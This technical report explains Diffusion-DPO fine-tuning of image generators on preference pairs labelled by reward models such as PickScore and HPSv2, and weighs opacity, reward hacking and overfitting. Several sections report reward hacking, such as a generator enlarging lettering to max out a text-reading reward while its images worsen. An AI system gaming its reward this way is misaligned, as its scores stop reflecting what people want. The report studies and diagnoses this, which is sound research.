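# Labelling preference pairs with reward models to fine-tune diffusion models: opacity, reward hacking, overfitting and the alternatives

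## Diffusion models, preference pairs and the Diffusion-DPO loss

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. One example is Stable Diffusion, the open text-to-image system whose versions 1.5 and XL appear in most experiments on this subject. After its initial training, such a model imitates captioned pictures from the web, including their faults. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish et al., 2026) lists the usual faults: wrong object counts and colours, blur and artefacts, and sometimes explicit or violent content that nobody requested.

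Developers therefore often add a second round of training on preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for one prompt, a winner and a loser. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, names Stable Diffusion 3, MovieGen, HunyuanVideo and Wan among the industrial systems whose developers used preference training or reinforcement learning after pretraining.

A labeller has to decide which output in each pair wins. The labeller can be a person, who is slow and costs money, or a reward model, a network that gives an image and its prompt a single score meant to predict human preference. Reward models label cheaply and in bulk, but researchers disagree about whether their labels are good enough to train on. That disagreement depends on details of the training method, Diffusion-DPO, so this report explains the method first.

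### Learning to remove noise

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling good images. The training program takes a clean image x_0, picks a timestep t at random between 1 and T (T is typically 1,000), draws random noise ε of the same size as the image, and mixes the two:

x_t = a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t²) · ε

The number a_t is close to 1 at the first timesteps, where the image is almost intact, and close to 0 at the last, where almost only noise remains. The network receives the noisy image x_t, the timestep and the caption, and predicts the added noise ε. Its loss is the squared distance between the prediction and ε. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives this objective from a bound on the probability that the model assigns to its training data. The noise-prediction error is therefore a rough stand-in for probability. The lower a model's error on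 an image, the more likely the model is to produce images like it.

For example, if a pixel's clean value is 0.5, a_t is 0.8 and the noise is −1, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If the network predicts −0.9 for the noise, the squared error is 0.01, and solving for the clean value with that prediction gives 0.425. Stable Diffusion does the same on a compressed version of the image, called its latent, because working with the full-size image would take far more computation.

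To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network at each timestep in reverse order. At each step it subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise and adds back a little fresh noise. The original scheme uses about 1,000 steps. Removing all the noise in one step would produce a blur, because the best guess from a heavily noised image, in the squared-error sense, is an average of all the clean images that could lie behind it. With small steps, the early, noisy stages settle the layout and the late ones fill in the detail.

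The network receives the prompt as an extra input at every step. Most samplers also strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) explains and then adapts to preferences. The sampler predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then multiplies the difference between the two predictions by a weight that is usually greater than 1. The image then follows the prompt more closely than it would without guidance.

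### Pairs, and a model of who wins

The standard source of preference pairs is Pick-a-Pic, a dataset labelled by humans. To collect it, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which anyone could type a prompt, receive two images, and choose one or declare a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The users were volunteers who wanted pictures, reached through Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Facebook. When the paper was written, they had made 968,965 rankings on 66,798 prompts.

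Most Diffusion-DPO work uses the second version of the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Jiang and colleagues report that it has about 900,000 pairs but only 58,000 prompts, or some fifteen pairs per prompt. The images came from several generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and early variants of Stable Diffusion XL, so fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on this dataset means training it mostly on other models' images.

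Turning choices into training needs some assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that every image x has, for a prompt c, a hidden score S(c, x), and that the chance of one image beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(winner beats loser) = sigmoid(S(c, winner) − S(c, loser)), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

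An image has a 0.50 chance of being preferred over another with the same score, 0.73 if it leads by one point, and 0.95 if it leads by three. Adding a hundred points to every score does not change these probabilities. The model allows for disagreement, since the lower-scoring image is still preferred sometimes, but it reduces everything people care about in a picture to one number.

The most direct use of this formula is to fit a reward model, a network trained to output scores. For each pair, the loss is −log of the probability that the formula gives to the observed choice. Diffusion-DPO uses the same formula without training a separate reward model.

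### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of tuning a model on preferences. Suppose that the score S is known. RLHF looks for a generator p that maximises

average of S(c, x) over the generator's own images − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are equal. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from p_ref.

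For each prompt this problem has an exact solution:

p(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(S(c, x) / β) / Z(c)

The ideal tuned generator is the reference model with each image's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the image's score. Z(c) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model produces two images equally often, and one scores a point higher. With β = 1 the tuned generator produces the higher-scoring image 2.7 times as often as the other, and with β = 0.25 about 55 times as often. Lai and colleagues warn that a small β reduces diversity and risks instability and reward hacking, while a large β changes the generator little.

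Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised for language models in 2023, comes from solving the same equation for the score:

S(c, x) = β · log[p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)] + β · log Z(c)

Read this way, any tuned generator already contains a reward. The reward for an image is, up to a constant, the log of how much more likely the tuned model is to make it than the reference model was. Z(c) is hopeless to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and both images of a pair share the prompt. When the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other, Z(c) drops out. What is left is a loss in p and p_ref alone:

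loss = −log sigmoid(β · log[p(winner|c) / p_ref(winner|c)] − β · log[p(loser|c) / p_ref(loser|c)])

A language model can compute the probability of a text directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model can't do this for an image, because it could have reached the image along countless denoising paths, and the image's probability is a sum over all of them.

Wallace and colleagues solved this in Diffusion-DPO (2024), which Lai and colleagues restate in full. Diffusion-DPO applies the preference to the whole path that led to the finished image, rather than to the image alone. Each denoising step depends only on the step before, so the log-ratio for a path is a sum of log-ratios for single steps. That sum and an average over paths are still inside the −log sigmoid. Because −log sigmoid is convex, Jensen's inequality allows the averages to move outside it, which gives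 an upper bound on the original loss. Training can then pick one timestep at random for each pair and multiply by T, instead of adding up all the steps.

The paths that end in a given image are still hard to sample. As Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, Diffusion-DPO approximates them with the ordinary forward process, which adds noise to the image. Each denoising step is a Gaussian with the same spread for the tuned and the reference model, so the log-ratio of the two steps reduces to a difference of squared errors in predicting the noise. Ordinary diffusion training uses the same errors, and computing them takes one pass through each network per image.

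The loss is then short enough to work by hand. Write e_w and e_l for the tuned model's squared errors on the noised winner and loser, and r_w and r_l for the reference model's errors on the same two noised images:

loss = −log sigmoid(−B[(e_w − r_w) − (e_l − r_l)])

B combines the constants β and T, the number of timesteps, with a timestep weight that implementations usually hold fixed. The formula approximates a bound on the DPO loss, and a low value does not guarantee that the winner has become more probable.

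### One pair, worked through

At the first training step the tuned model and the reference model are identical, so the bracket is zero, the sigmoid is 0.50, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some updates e_w = 0.90 and e_l = 1.05, while both reference errors are 1.00, and let B be 10. The tuned model's error is 0.10 lower than the reference model's on the winner and 0.05 higher on the loser, so the bracket is −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15. Multiplying by −10 gives 1.5, the sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20.

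The margin, 0.15 here, is how much more the tuned model has improved over the reference model on the winner than on the loser. The loss depends only on this margin. Three variations on the example show the consequences.

If the label is swapped, so that the old loser is now the winner, the margin becomes −0.15 and the loss becomes 1.70. The next update will then push the generator strongly in the opposite direction. The formula has no term for how sure the labeller was or how much better the winner is, so a label that was little more than a guess has the same weight as an obvious one.

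If we keep the original label but set e_w = 1.10 and e_l = 1.25, the tuned model has become worse on both images, but more so on the loser, so the margin is again 0.15 and the loss again 0.20. This happens in real training. When Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the standard loss in *Diffusion-SDPO*, both errors rose as the margin widened. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence of picture quality, whoever labelled the pairs.

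The worked case uses B = 10 to keep the arithmetic simple. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, give 2,500 as a typical value, at which a margin of only 0.0006 brings the loss down to 0.20. They also differentiate the loss and find something close to ordinary fine-tuning. Each update lowers the error on the winner, raises it on the loser, and scales both by B · sigmoid(−B · margin). In the worked case the sigmoid factor falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.18, so a pair affects training less as the model learns to separate it. With B in the thousands, this factor behaves almost like a switch. Practitioners compensate with learning rates as small as 10^(−8) and with limits on the size of each update. Li and colleagues think image models need many small corrections over a long run, which the switch suits poorly, so they replace it with a straight line.

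Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction from image to noise) instead of the noise. Li and colleagues show that the same derivation works for these models and gives nearly the same loss, with velocity errors in place of noise errors.

### Three set-ups that share a vocabulary

The Diffusion-DPO loss does not use a reward model, but the preference pairs may still have been labelled by one. Diffusion-DPO is often described in papers as doing away with the reward model, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing the loss from the data.

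In the simplest case, people label the pairs and Diffusion-DPO trains on them without using a reward model. Fine-tuning a model on Pick-a-Pic as published is an example.

A researcher can also use Diffusion-DPO with pairs labelled by a reward model. Before training, the reward model scores both images in each pair, and the higher-scoring image becomes the winner. The loss, images and training code can stay the same. As baselines, Zhao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the first 100,000 rows of Pick-a-Pic twice, once with the human labels and once with the order set by ImageReward, a reward model. Reward models can also score larger groups of images. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes grouping all the Pick-a-Pic images for a prompt into one list and attaching reward-model scores to them offline.

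In reinforcement learning against a reward model, by contrast, the generator makes new images during training. The reward model scores them, the training program changes the generator to raise the scores, and the cycle repeats. Lamba and colleagues describe the denoising steps as a chain of decisions with a single reward at the end, when the image is complete. A popular current version is GRPO, which compares the scores within a group of images. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) treats GRPO and DPO as the online and offline branches of one family.

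In reinforcement learning, the generator can start producing unusual images during training, and the reward model will keep scoring them. In Diffusion-DPO, the reward model labels pairs of existing images before fine-tuning starts, so its mistakes can reach the generator only through those labels. A failure seen in reinforcement learning is therefore a reason to look for the same failure in Diffusion-DPO, but it does not show that the failure occurs there.

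### Three complaints

Zhao and colleagues propose a different way of making preference pairs. In their abstract, they raise three objections to reward-model labels, and most later criticism falls into one of these three categories.

- **Opacity:** the label records which image won and nothing about why.
- **Reward hacking:** the generator learns to exploit the reward model's errors, and its scores rise without its images getting better.
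- **Overfitting:** the generator fits the particular training pairs so closely that its outputs for new prompts stop improving or get worse.

Opacity is a property of the label, and one can check it by looking at the data. Reward hacking and overfitting happen to the generator during training, and they are easy to confuse because both can produce ugly images while the training loss looks healthy.

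*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy at the expense of the true objective. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem in measurable terms, as scores increasing while people judge the images to be worse. *GDRO* (2026) reports a clear case from reinforcement learning, in which the reward came from a program that reads text in images. The generator learned to enlarge the lettering until it crowded out the rest of the picture. The reward reached its target of 1.0, but the images lost detail and matched their prompts less closely. The problem persists in large current systems. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encouraged garbled text that no prompt had requested.

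A generator can overfit even when every label is correct, by learning the quirks of the training pairs instead of what made the winners better. Jiang and colleagues produced this overfitting in a small experiment with points on a plane. They drew the points from eight clusters, labelled four clusters good and four bad, and ran Diffusion-DPO on a small network with random pairs. The tuned model did not match the ideal distribution, and with longer training it collapsed onto part of that distribution.

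Researchers can separate the two by generating images for prompts outside the training data and measuring both the labeller's score and people's judgement of those images as training goes on.

| | Labeller's score on new prompts | People's judgement on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training is working | rises | rises |
| Reward hacking | keeps rising | stalls or falls |
| Overfitting | stalls or falls | stalls or falls |

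The score has to come from the same reward model that labelled the pairs. If a different reward model's score falls while the labeller's rises, that suggests hacking, but the second model has its own errors and cannot replace human judgement. In a single run, the labeller's score can keep rising after people stop seeing any improvement, which is hacking, and then fall as the generator overfits. When people label the pairs, there is no labeller's score to exploit, so a generator tuned on Pick-a-Pic's own labels can overfit but cannot hack its labeller in this strict sense.

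## How a reward model turns two images into a label

Labelling pairs with a reward model takes six steps:

1. Collect a set of prompts.
2. Generate several images for each prompt, or take them from an existing dataset.
3. Run the reward model on each image and its prompt to get a score.
4. Choose which images of the same prompt to pair.
5. Mark the higher-scoring image of each pair as the winner.
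6. Discard the scores and keep the pairs.

In *Curriculum-DPO++*, Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images for each of the 200 prompts in DrawBench, a standard test list. Scoring all 100,000 images with the reward model takes little compute, but the 500 images for each prompt can form 124,750 different pairs, so the choice of pairs largely determines what the generator learns from. Researchers who relabel Pick-a-Pic avoid that choice because its images already come in pairs, and the reward model only has to pick a winner in each.

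### The scorers

Most scorers in common use date from 2022 and 2023 and start from CLIP, a network whose image and text encoders give an image and a matching caption similar encodings. PickScore, the simplest, is a large CLIP model that Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned on 583,747 Pick-a-Pic examples in less than an hour on eight GPUs. Its score is the inner product of the image and text encodings, multiplied by a learned constant.

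PickScore scored 70.5% at predicting users' choices on 500 test pairs, under a rule that gives half a point when either the user or the predictor, but not both, declares a tie. Random guessing earns 56.8% under that rule, and human experts earned 68.0%. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but they also explain that the humans were at a disadvantage. The "experts" were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess a user's choice without knowing the user's idea for the picture. The 2.5-point lead is also only about a dozen pairs.

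In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built their reward model on BLIP, which combines image and text features before producing a score. Their annotators rated images for fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt, then ranked four to nine images at a time. The rankings gave 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts.

HPSv2 is another fine-tuned CLIP. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected 798,090 choices and tried to remove two biases of earlier datasets. They added real photographs and images from generators other than Stable Diffusion, and had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts because 28.5% of those in their source collection contained the word "artstation".

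The LAION aesthetic predictor is a linear layer on top of CLIP's image encoding, fitted to people's ratings of photographs and generated pictures. Its input doesn't include the prompt, so a picture of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a cat. On Pick-a-Pic, it did no better than guessing.

The newer scorers replace CLIP with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. They gathered 1.17 million comparisons. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for those that came from Midjourney users. Of the annotated pairs, they trained only on those where confidence in the annotators' verdict exceeded 95%. HPSv3 computes a score from the VLM's internal features without writing any text, so, like PickScore, it gives no reasons. UnifiedReward,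 another VLM-based scorer from 2025, covers video as well as images and can compare two outputs directly.

Some scorers learn from no human choices in this last stage. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes VP-Score, which uses ImageReward's design but learned from a multimodal language model's labels. It was competitive with scorers trained on human choices.

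Ma and colleagues tested the main scorers on four sets of human choices. The table gives the percentage of choices that each scorer predicted correctly.

| | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward test set | HPSv3 test set | HPSv2 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 60.8 | 57.1 | 48.6 | 65.1 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 76.8 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 58.6 | 74.0 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 65.6 | 79.8 |
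| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 76.9 | 85.4 |

Scorers tend to do well on data similar to their training data. ImageReward is barely ahead of untuned CLIP on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2 trails PickScore there by almost seven points. HPSv3 has its largest lead, 11 points, on its own test set. On the other three sets it beats the best older scorer in the table by 1 to 2.5 points, so the move to a large VLM has helped rather little on other people's data.

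Accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the prompt. In *DPOK* (2023), ImageReward's accuracy ranged from 74% to 86% on simple prompts about colour, count, location and composition. On complex prompts from real users, it was 65%.

### How often people agree with each other

Judged by how often it agrees with people, ImageReward, at about 65% accuracy, is about as good a labeller as one more annotator. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and two researchers on 71.2%. ImageReward agreed with the annotators on 65.3% of pairs and with the researchers on 64.5%.

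Ratings of single images show similar disagreement. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three annotators scored each image on a five-point scale. All three gave the same score for about a quarter of the images, and their scores were within one point of each other for about 85%.

Agreement also depends on which images people compare. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Pairs for Diffusion-DPO often come from a single generator, so agreement on many of them is probably close to the lower figure, and a scorer's overall accuracy on a mixed test set overstates its accuracy on such pairs.

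A reward model's errors are harder to remove than a person's, even when the two have equal agreement rates. Different annotators make different mistakes, and a majority vote cancels many of them. In Xu and colleagues' data, the majority of annotators agreed with the researchers 73.4% of the time, against 65.3% for a single annotator. A reward model gives the same answer every time, so running it again cancels no errors. If it overrates saturated colours, it will do so across the whole dataset, and the labels will consistently train the generator to produce them. Labelling with several reward models can reduce this problem but takes more computation.

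### What one bit leaves out

PickScore and ImageReward learned their scores through the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the gap between two scores a definite meaning:

- A gap of 0.1 implies a preference of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)) = 0.52.
- A gap of 2 implies a preference of 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88.

If the scorer's probabilities are well calibrated, people would reverse the first label 48 times in 100 and the second 12 times in 100. After step 6, both pairs look the same, and the Diffusion-DPO loss treats them alike.

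A loss could make use of the gap. Write m for B times the margin, and P for the probability that the score gap implies. The ordinary loss, −log sigmoid(m), keeps falling as m grows, so no margin is ever large enough. A loss with a soft label would be

−P · log sigmoid(m) − (1 − P) · log sigmoid(−m)

This is lowest when sigmoid(m) equals P. That happens at m = 0.1 for the first pair and m = 2 for the second, so the generator would learn a slight preference from the first and a strong one from the second. Kirstain and colleagues used such soft labels to train PickScore, counting a tie as half a win for each image. HPSv3 also estimates a spread around each score, and step 6 discards that too.

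When Wu and colleagues compared generators, people agreed more often where the difference in HPSv2 scores was larger. This is some evidence that a wider gap makes a label safer, but it doesn't show that the exact percentages are right. Gaps from different scorers also aren't comparable. The aesthetic predictor was trained on absolute ratings, so a one-point difference on its scale is not a Bradley-Terry gap. Even HPSv2 scores are reported in different units, with an untuned Stable Diffusion scoring about 0.28 in one paper and about 24 in another.

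### Choosing which pairs to keep

The simplest way to use the score gap without changing the loss is to set a threshold. Croitoru and colleagues drop pairs whose scores are too close, arguing that the generator would otherwise fit the reward model's biases. This also removes subtle comparisons, which may be the ones a good generator still needs. A threshold doesn't remove pairs in which the reward model scores the worse image much higher.

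Another option is to pair the best image of a group with the worst, which maximises the gap between their scores. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, compared this with random pairing and found little difference. Best-with-worst pairing gave an average PickScore of 21.43, against 21.21 for random pairing, but a slightly lower HPSv2 score.

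Choosing the two images from a larger group was not reliably better either. Going from four candidates to eight raised the HPSv2 and ImageReward scores but lowered PickScore and the aesthetic score. Liang and colleagues suspect that the worst of eight is worse than what the generator normally produces, so training the generator to avoid it teaches little. The top-scoring image in a larger group is also more likely to be one the scorer overrates. These tests used half-finished images that differed only in detail, so the results may not apply to pairs of finished images.

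Curriculum-DPO, which Croitoru and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps pairs with a range of score gaps but sorts them into five batches, from the widest gap to the narrowest. Training starts with the first batch and adds the next after every 400 updates, while keeping the earlier pairs. The generator is meant to learn to tell a broken picture from a coherent one before it learns finer distinctions. All five batches are in use after 1,600 updates, so in a run of 10,000 the curriculum limits the choice of pairs only during the first 16%.

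Curriculum-DPO++ adds a second schedule, for the size of the trainable part of the network. Croitoru and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They start with smaller matrices in only the middle layers, then enlarge the matrices and add outer layers as they introduce harder pairs. They argue that training at full capacity from the start would overfit the network to the easy pairs.

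On DrawBench prompts, when the aesthetic predictor labelled the pairs, Stable Diffusion's average aesthetic score rose from 5.43 before tuning to 5.62 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO, 5.71 with Curriculum-DPO and 5.89 with Curriculum-DPO++. When HPSv2 labelled them, ordering the pairs raised the score only from 0.2672 to 0.2681, less than the variation between runs, while Curriculum-DPO++ reached 0.2955. Ordering helped more on a latent consistency model, a version of Stable Diffusion that makes images in a few steps. The curriculum also matched ordinary Diffusion-DPO with a tenth as many images per prompt.

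All these scores and win rates come from the same reward models that labelled the pairs. They show that the curriculum transfers a reward model's preferences into the generator more efficiently, but they can't show whether people would like the images more. A generator that had learned to exploit HPSv2 would produce the same kind of result.

### Labelling while the image is still forming

Diffusion-DPO applies the same label at every noise level, although the label describes only the finished images. Liang and colleagues give an example with two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The winner has the better layout, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. The late denoising steps determine the detail, so using this label at those steps trains the model to produce the worse detail.

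Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) makes a new label at each denoising step. Starting from one noisy image, the generator takes the next step four times with different random noise. A scorer picks the best and the worst of the four results, and a DPO loss trains the generator on that pair. The program then picks one of the four at random and continues from it. Because the candidates share everything up to that step, they differ mainly in detail.

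This approach no longer separates labelling from training. The reward model scores new images as the generator changes, as in reinforcement learning, so its errors can compound in the same way.

It also has to score images that are still full of noise, which ordinary scorers were not trained on. One remedy is to score the generator's current prediction of the clean image instead, but early predictions are blurry. Xu and colleagues tracked ImageReward's scores for these predictions over a 40-step run on one prompt. Every image scored low up to step 15, and the scores could separate good results from bad only after about step 30.

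Liang and colleagues therefore retrained PickScore for the task. They took human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic, added the same noise to both images, and trained the scorer to predict the original choice from the noisy versions, with the timestep as an extra input. This assumes that the preference survives the noise. They then tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different scorers as the labeller:

| Labeller used in SPO | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
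|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned generator) | 20.53 | 23.79 | −0.16 | 5.37 |
| Ordinary PickScore | 20.28 | 23.09 | −0.30 | 5.41 |
| Retrained, without the timestep | 21.19 | 25.84 | 0.14 | 5.68 |
| Retrained, with the timestep | 21.43 | 26.45 | 0.17 | 5.89 |

When ordinary PickScore labelled the pairs, the generator ended up worse than before tuning on three of the four scores, including PickScore itself. The labels on noisy images were too poor for the generator to learn even what PickScore prefers in finished images. Reward hacking would have raised the PickScore instead. The retrained scorer can also fail on noisy images. SPO leaves out the noisiest quarter of the timesteps, and including them lowered the average PickScore to 19.77.

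Ten people compared 300 pairs of images from Stable Diffusion XL, and SPO beat Diffusion-DPO in 58% of cases on visual appeal and 53% on general preference. Diffusion-DPO scored higher on GenEval, an automatic test of whether the objects, colours and positions match the prompt, with 59.6 against 55.2. That fits SPO's design, since comparing near-identical candidates gives little information about layout. SPO needs random noise at every step, so Liang and colleagues consider it unsuitable for flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.

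*Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for starting both branches from the same noisy image. It analyses D3PO, which trains on two separate denoising paths. D3PO's update contains the intended difference between winner and loser, but also the difference between the network's predictions for the two paths. When the network responds similarly to both noisy inputs, this second term points towards the loser. If both branches start from the same noisy image, the two predictions are identical and the term vanishes.

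TailorPO compares two branches and needs no retrained scorer. Ideally, a noisy image's score would be the average score of all the finished images it could lead to. TailorPO approximates this average by scoring the generator's current estimate of the clean image.

To check the approximation, Ren and colleagues finished each noisy image 100 times and compared the average score with the score of the guess. The guess's aesthetic score was off by an average of 5.5% with 12 of 20 steps left and 0.5% with one step left. After long training, the error with 12 steps left grew to 13.3%. They argue that only the order of the two branches matters, and errors common to both do cancel. But 5.5% of a typical aesthetic score is about 0.3 points, which is a large error when the branches are nearly identical. TailorPO also trains at two noisier steps, for which they report no error.

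On Pick-a-Pic prompts, TailorPO reached an aesthetic score of 6.05, compared with 5.89 for SPO and 5.51 for Diffusion-DPO. TailorPO had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained directly on the scorers used to evaluate it, while SPO's labels came from the retrained PickScore.

TailorPO continues each image from the winning branch, but when Liang and colleagues tried that in SPO, the average PickScore fell from 21.43 to 17.87, far below that of the untuned generator. They concluded that the generator needs to train on a wider range of half-finished images. TailorPO trains at only five of the 20 steps and draws two candidates instead of four, which may be why it avoids the drop, but neither paper isolates the cause.

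## What a score-based label leaves out

The complaint that reward-model labels are opaque combines three problems. First, nobody can read the scorer's computation, because the score comes from a large neural network whose individual weights have no obvious meaning. Second, a single label comes without a reason. This would be true even if the scorer were perfectly readable, because the labelling program keeps only the winner. Third, nobody can say what a labelled dataset rewards as a whole. Zhao and colleagues object to black-box scores and to labels that give little insight into a choice. The third problem gets less attention, although a generator learns from the whole dataset.

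### Two identical labels with opposite lessons

Suppose a scorer simply averages two ratings between 0 and 1, one for how well an image matches its prompt and one for beauty. It scores these two pairs:

| | Winner: match, beauty | Loser: match, beauty | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.6 against 0.4 |
| Pair 2 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 against 0.4 |

The labels are opaque even though this scorer is as transparent as a scorer can be. In pair 1, the uglier image wins because it follows the prompt far better, which trains the generator to give up beauty for accuracy. In pair 2, the more beautiful image wins although it follows the prompt less well, which trains the generator to do the reverse. Both pairs get the same label. Keeping the scores to make soft labels wouldn't help, because the score gap is 0.2 in both pairs.

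A dataset of such pairs can go wrong without containing a single wrong label. If the two types are equally common, the winners lead by an average of 0.2 on both criteria. If only one pair in ten resembles pair 1, the winners trail the losers on prompt match by an average of 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.12. The generator would then probably learn to follow prompts less closely, although the developer chose a scorer that weighs match and beauty equally. (ViPO, covered in the section on overfitting, measures how often criteria conflict in Pick-a-Pic.)

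How a scorer weighs image quality against prompt match depends partly on how its annotators rated images. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Bias at the End of the Score* that HPSv2's annotators put image quality ahead of prompt match. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), ImageReward's separate ratings for prompt match make its score more sensitive to the prompt than PickScore's. Switching scorers therefore changes the weighting, but the change isn't recorded in the labels.

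### What this costs a developer

If a tuned generator starts to produce garish colours, the developer can't search the dataset for pairs that were decided by colour, because the labels don't record that. The developer also can't reduce the weight on colour, because the scorer has no separate setting for it. Zhao and colleagues add that uninformative labels can lead to reward hacking. Opacity makes a scorer's errors harder to notice before they reach the generator, though it doesn't cause them.

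Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, found this problem in inpainting, the task of filling in a masked part of an image. They labelled pairs with nine reward models and ran DPO separately on each set of labels. HPSv2 favoured bright light, vivid colours and busy compositions, while PickScore tended to favour the opposite. The better labeller depended on the generator. BrushNet already produces vivid images, and on one benchmark its rating from GPT-4 rose from 79.4 to 82.7 with PickScore's labels but only to 79.9 with HPSv2's. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer images and did slightly better with HPSv2's labels, at 84.7 against 84.2.

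Some of this is avoidable. Anyone who suspects a colour bias can measure the average saturation of winners and losers before training, without knowing the labeller's reasons. Problems that nobody thought to check for are harder to catch. Abdel Magid and colleagues mention that an earlier audit, Concept2Concept, found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. That was a fault in the images rather than the labels, but it shows how little people may know about a widely used training dataset.

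### RichHF-18K: writing the reasons down

RichHF-18K, the dataset introduced in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, records information that a bare label omits. It covers 18,000 Pick-a-Pic images, most of them photorealistic. Three trained annotators examined each image and clicked on every spot that looked malformed or contradicted the prompt. They then marked the words in the prompt that were depicted wrongly and rated the image's plausibility, prompt match, aesthetics and overall quality. In one image generated from the prompt "Two cats watering roses in a greenhouse", they marked "two", "watering" and "greenhouse".

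The researchers averaged the ratings and the marked regions, and used a majority vote for the words. The work took 27 annotators about 3,000 hours, or ten minutes per image. The annotators tended to mark too many faces and hands, partly because people look at those first.

Only about 10% of the Pick-a-Pic images the researchers checked were free of artefacts. Most winners in the dataset therefore probably have visible flaws, and a label that only marks which image won gives the generator no signal to avoid them.

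Across the test images, PickScore's scores had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.35 for prompt match, 0.13 for aesthetics and 0.01 for plausibility. This comparison is somewhat unfair because PickScore was trained to compare images made for the same prompt, not to rank images across prompts. But a correlation of 0.01 suggests that its labels contain very little information about plausibility, such as whether a hand has six fingers.

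A model trained on RichHF-18K did much better on plausibility, with a correlation of 0.69. It was weaker at explaining mismatches with the prompt, finding only about a third of the misaligned words. Its maps of mismatched regions were poor, perhaps because annotators had no obvious place to click when an object was missing. Zhao and colleagues note that the researchers released neither the model nor its code. *ImageDoctor* (2025), a later model tested on the same dataset, marks flawed regions and misaligned words and also writes out its reasoning.

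The RichHF researchers tested whether the richer feedback improves a generator by fine-tuning Muse, a masked transformer rather than a diffusion model. They generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, kept the one with the highest predicted plausibility if its score exceeded 0.8, and trained Muse on the kept images. Six people then compared the original and fine-tuned versions on 100 new prompts. They judged the fine-tuned version's images more plausible in 52% of cases, equally plausible in 31% and less plausible in 17%.

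That is a clear gain on the criterion the researchers selected for, but they chose the training images using only one of the four ratings and none of the marked regions or words. The procedure also used no rejected images, so the result is weak evidence about Diffusion-DPO. The researchers instead used the marked regions to repair images. They masked the flawed part, had Muse fill it in several times, and kept the most plausible result. This suggests a use that a bare label could not support, though the evidence for it consists of selected examples.

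### Experimenting on the scorer

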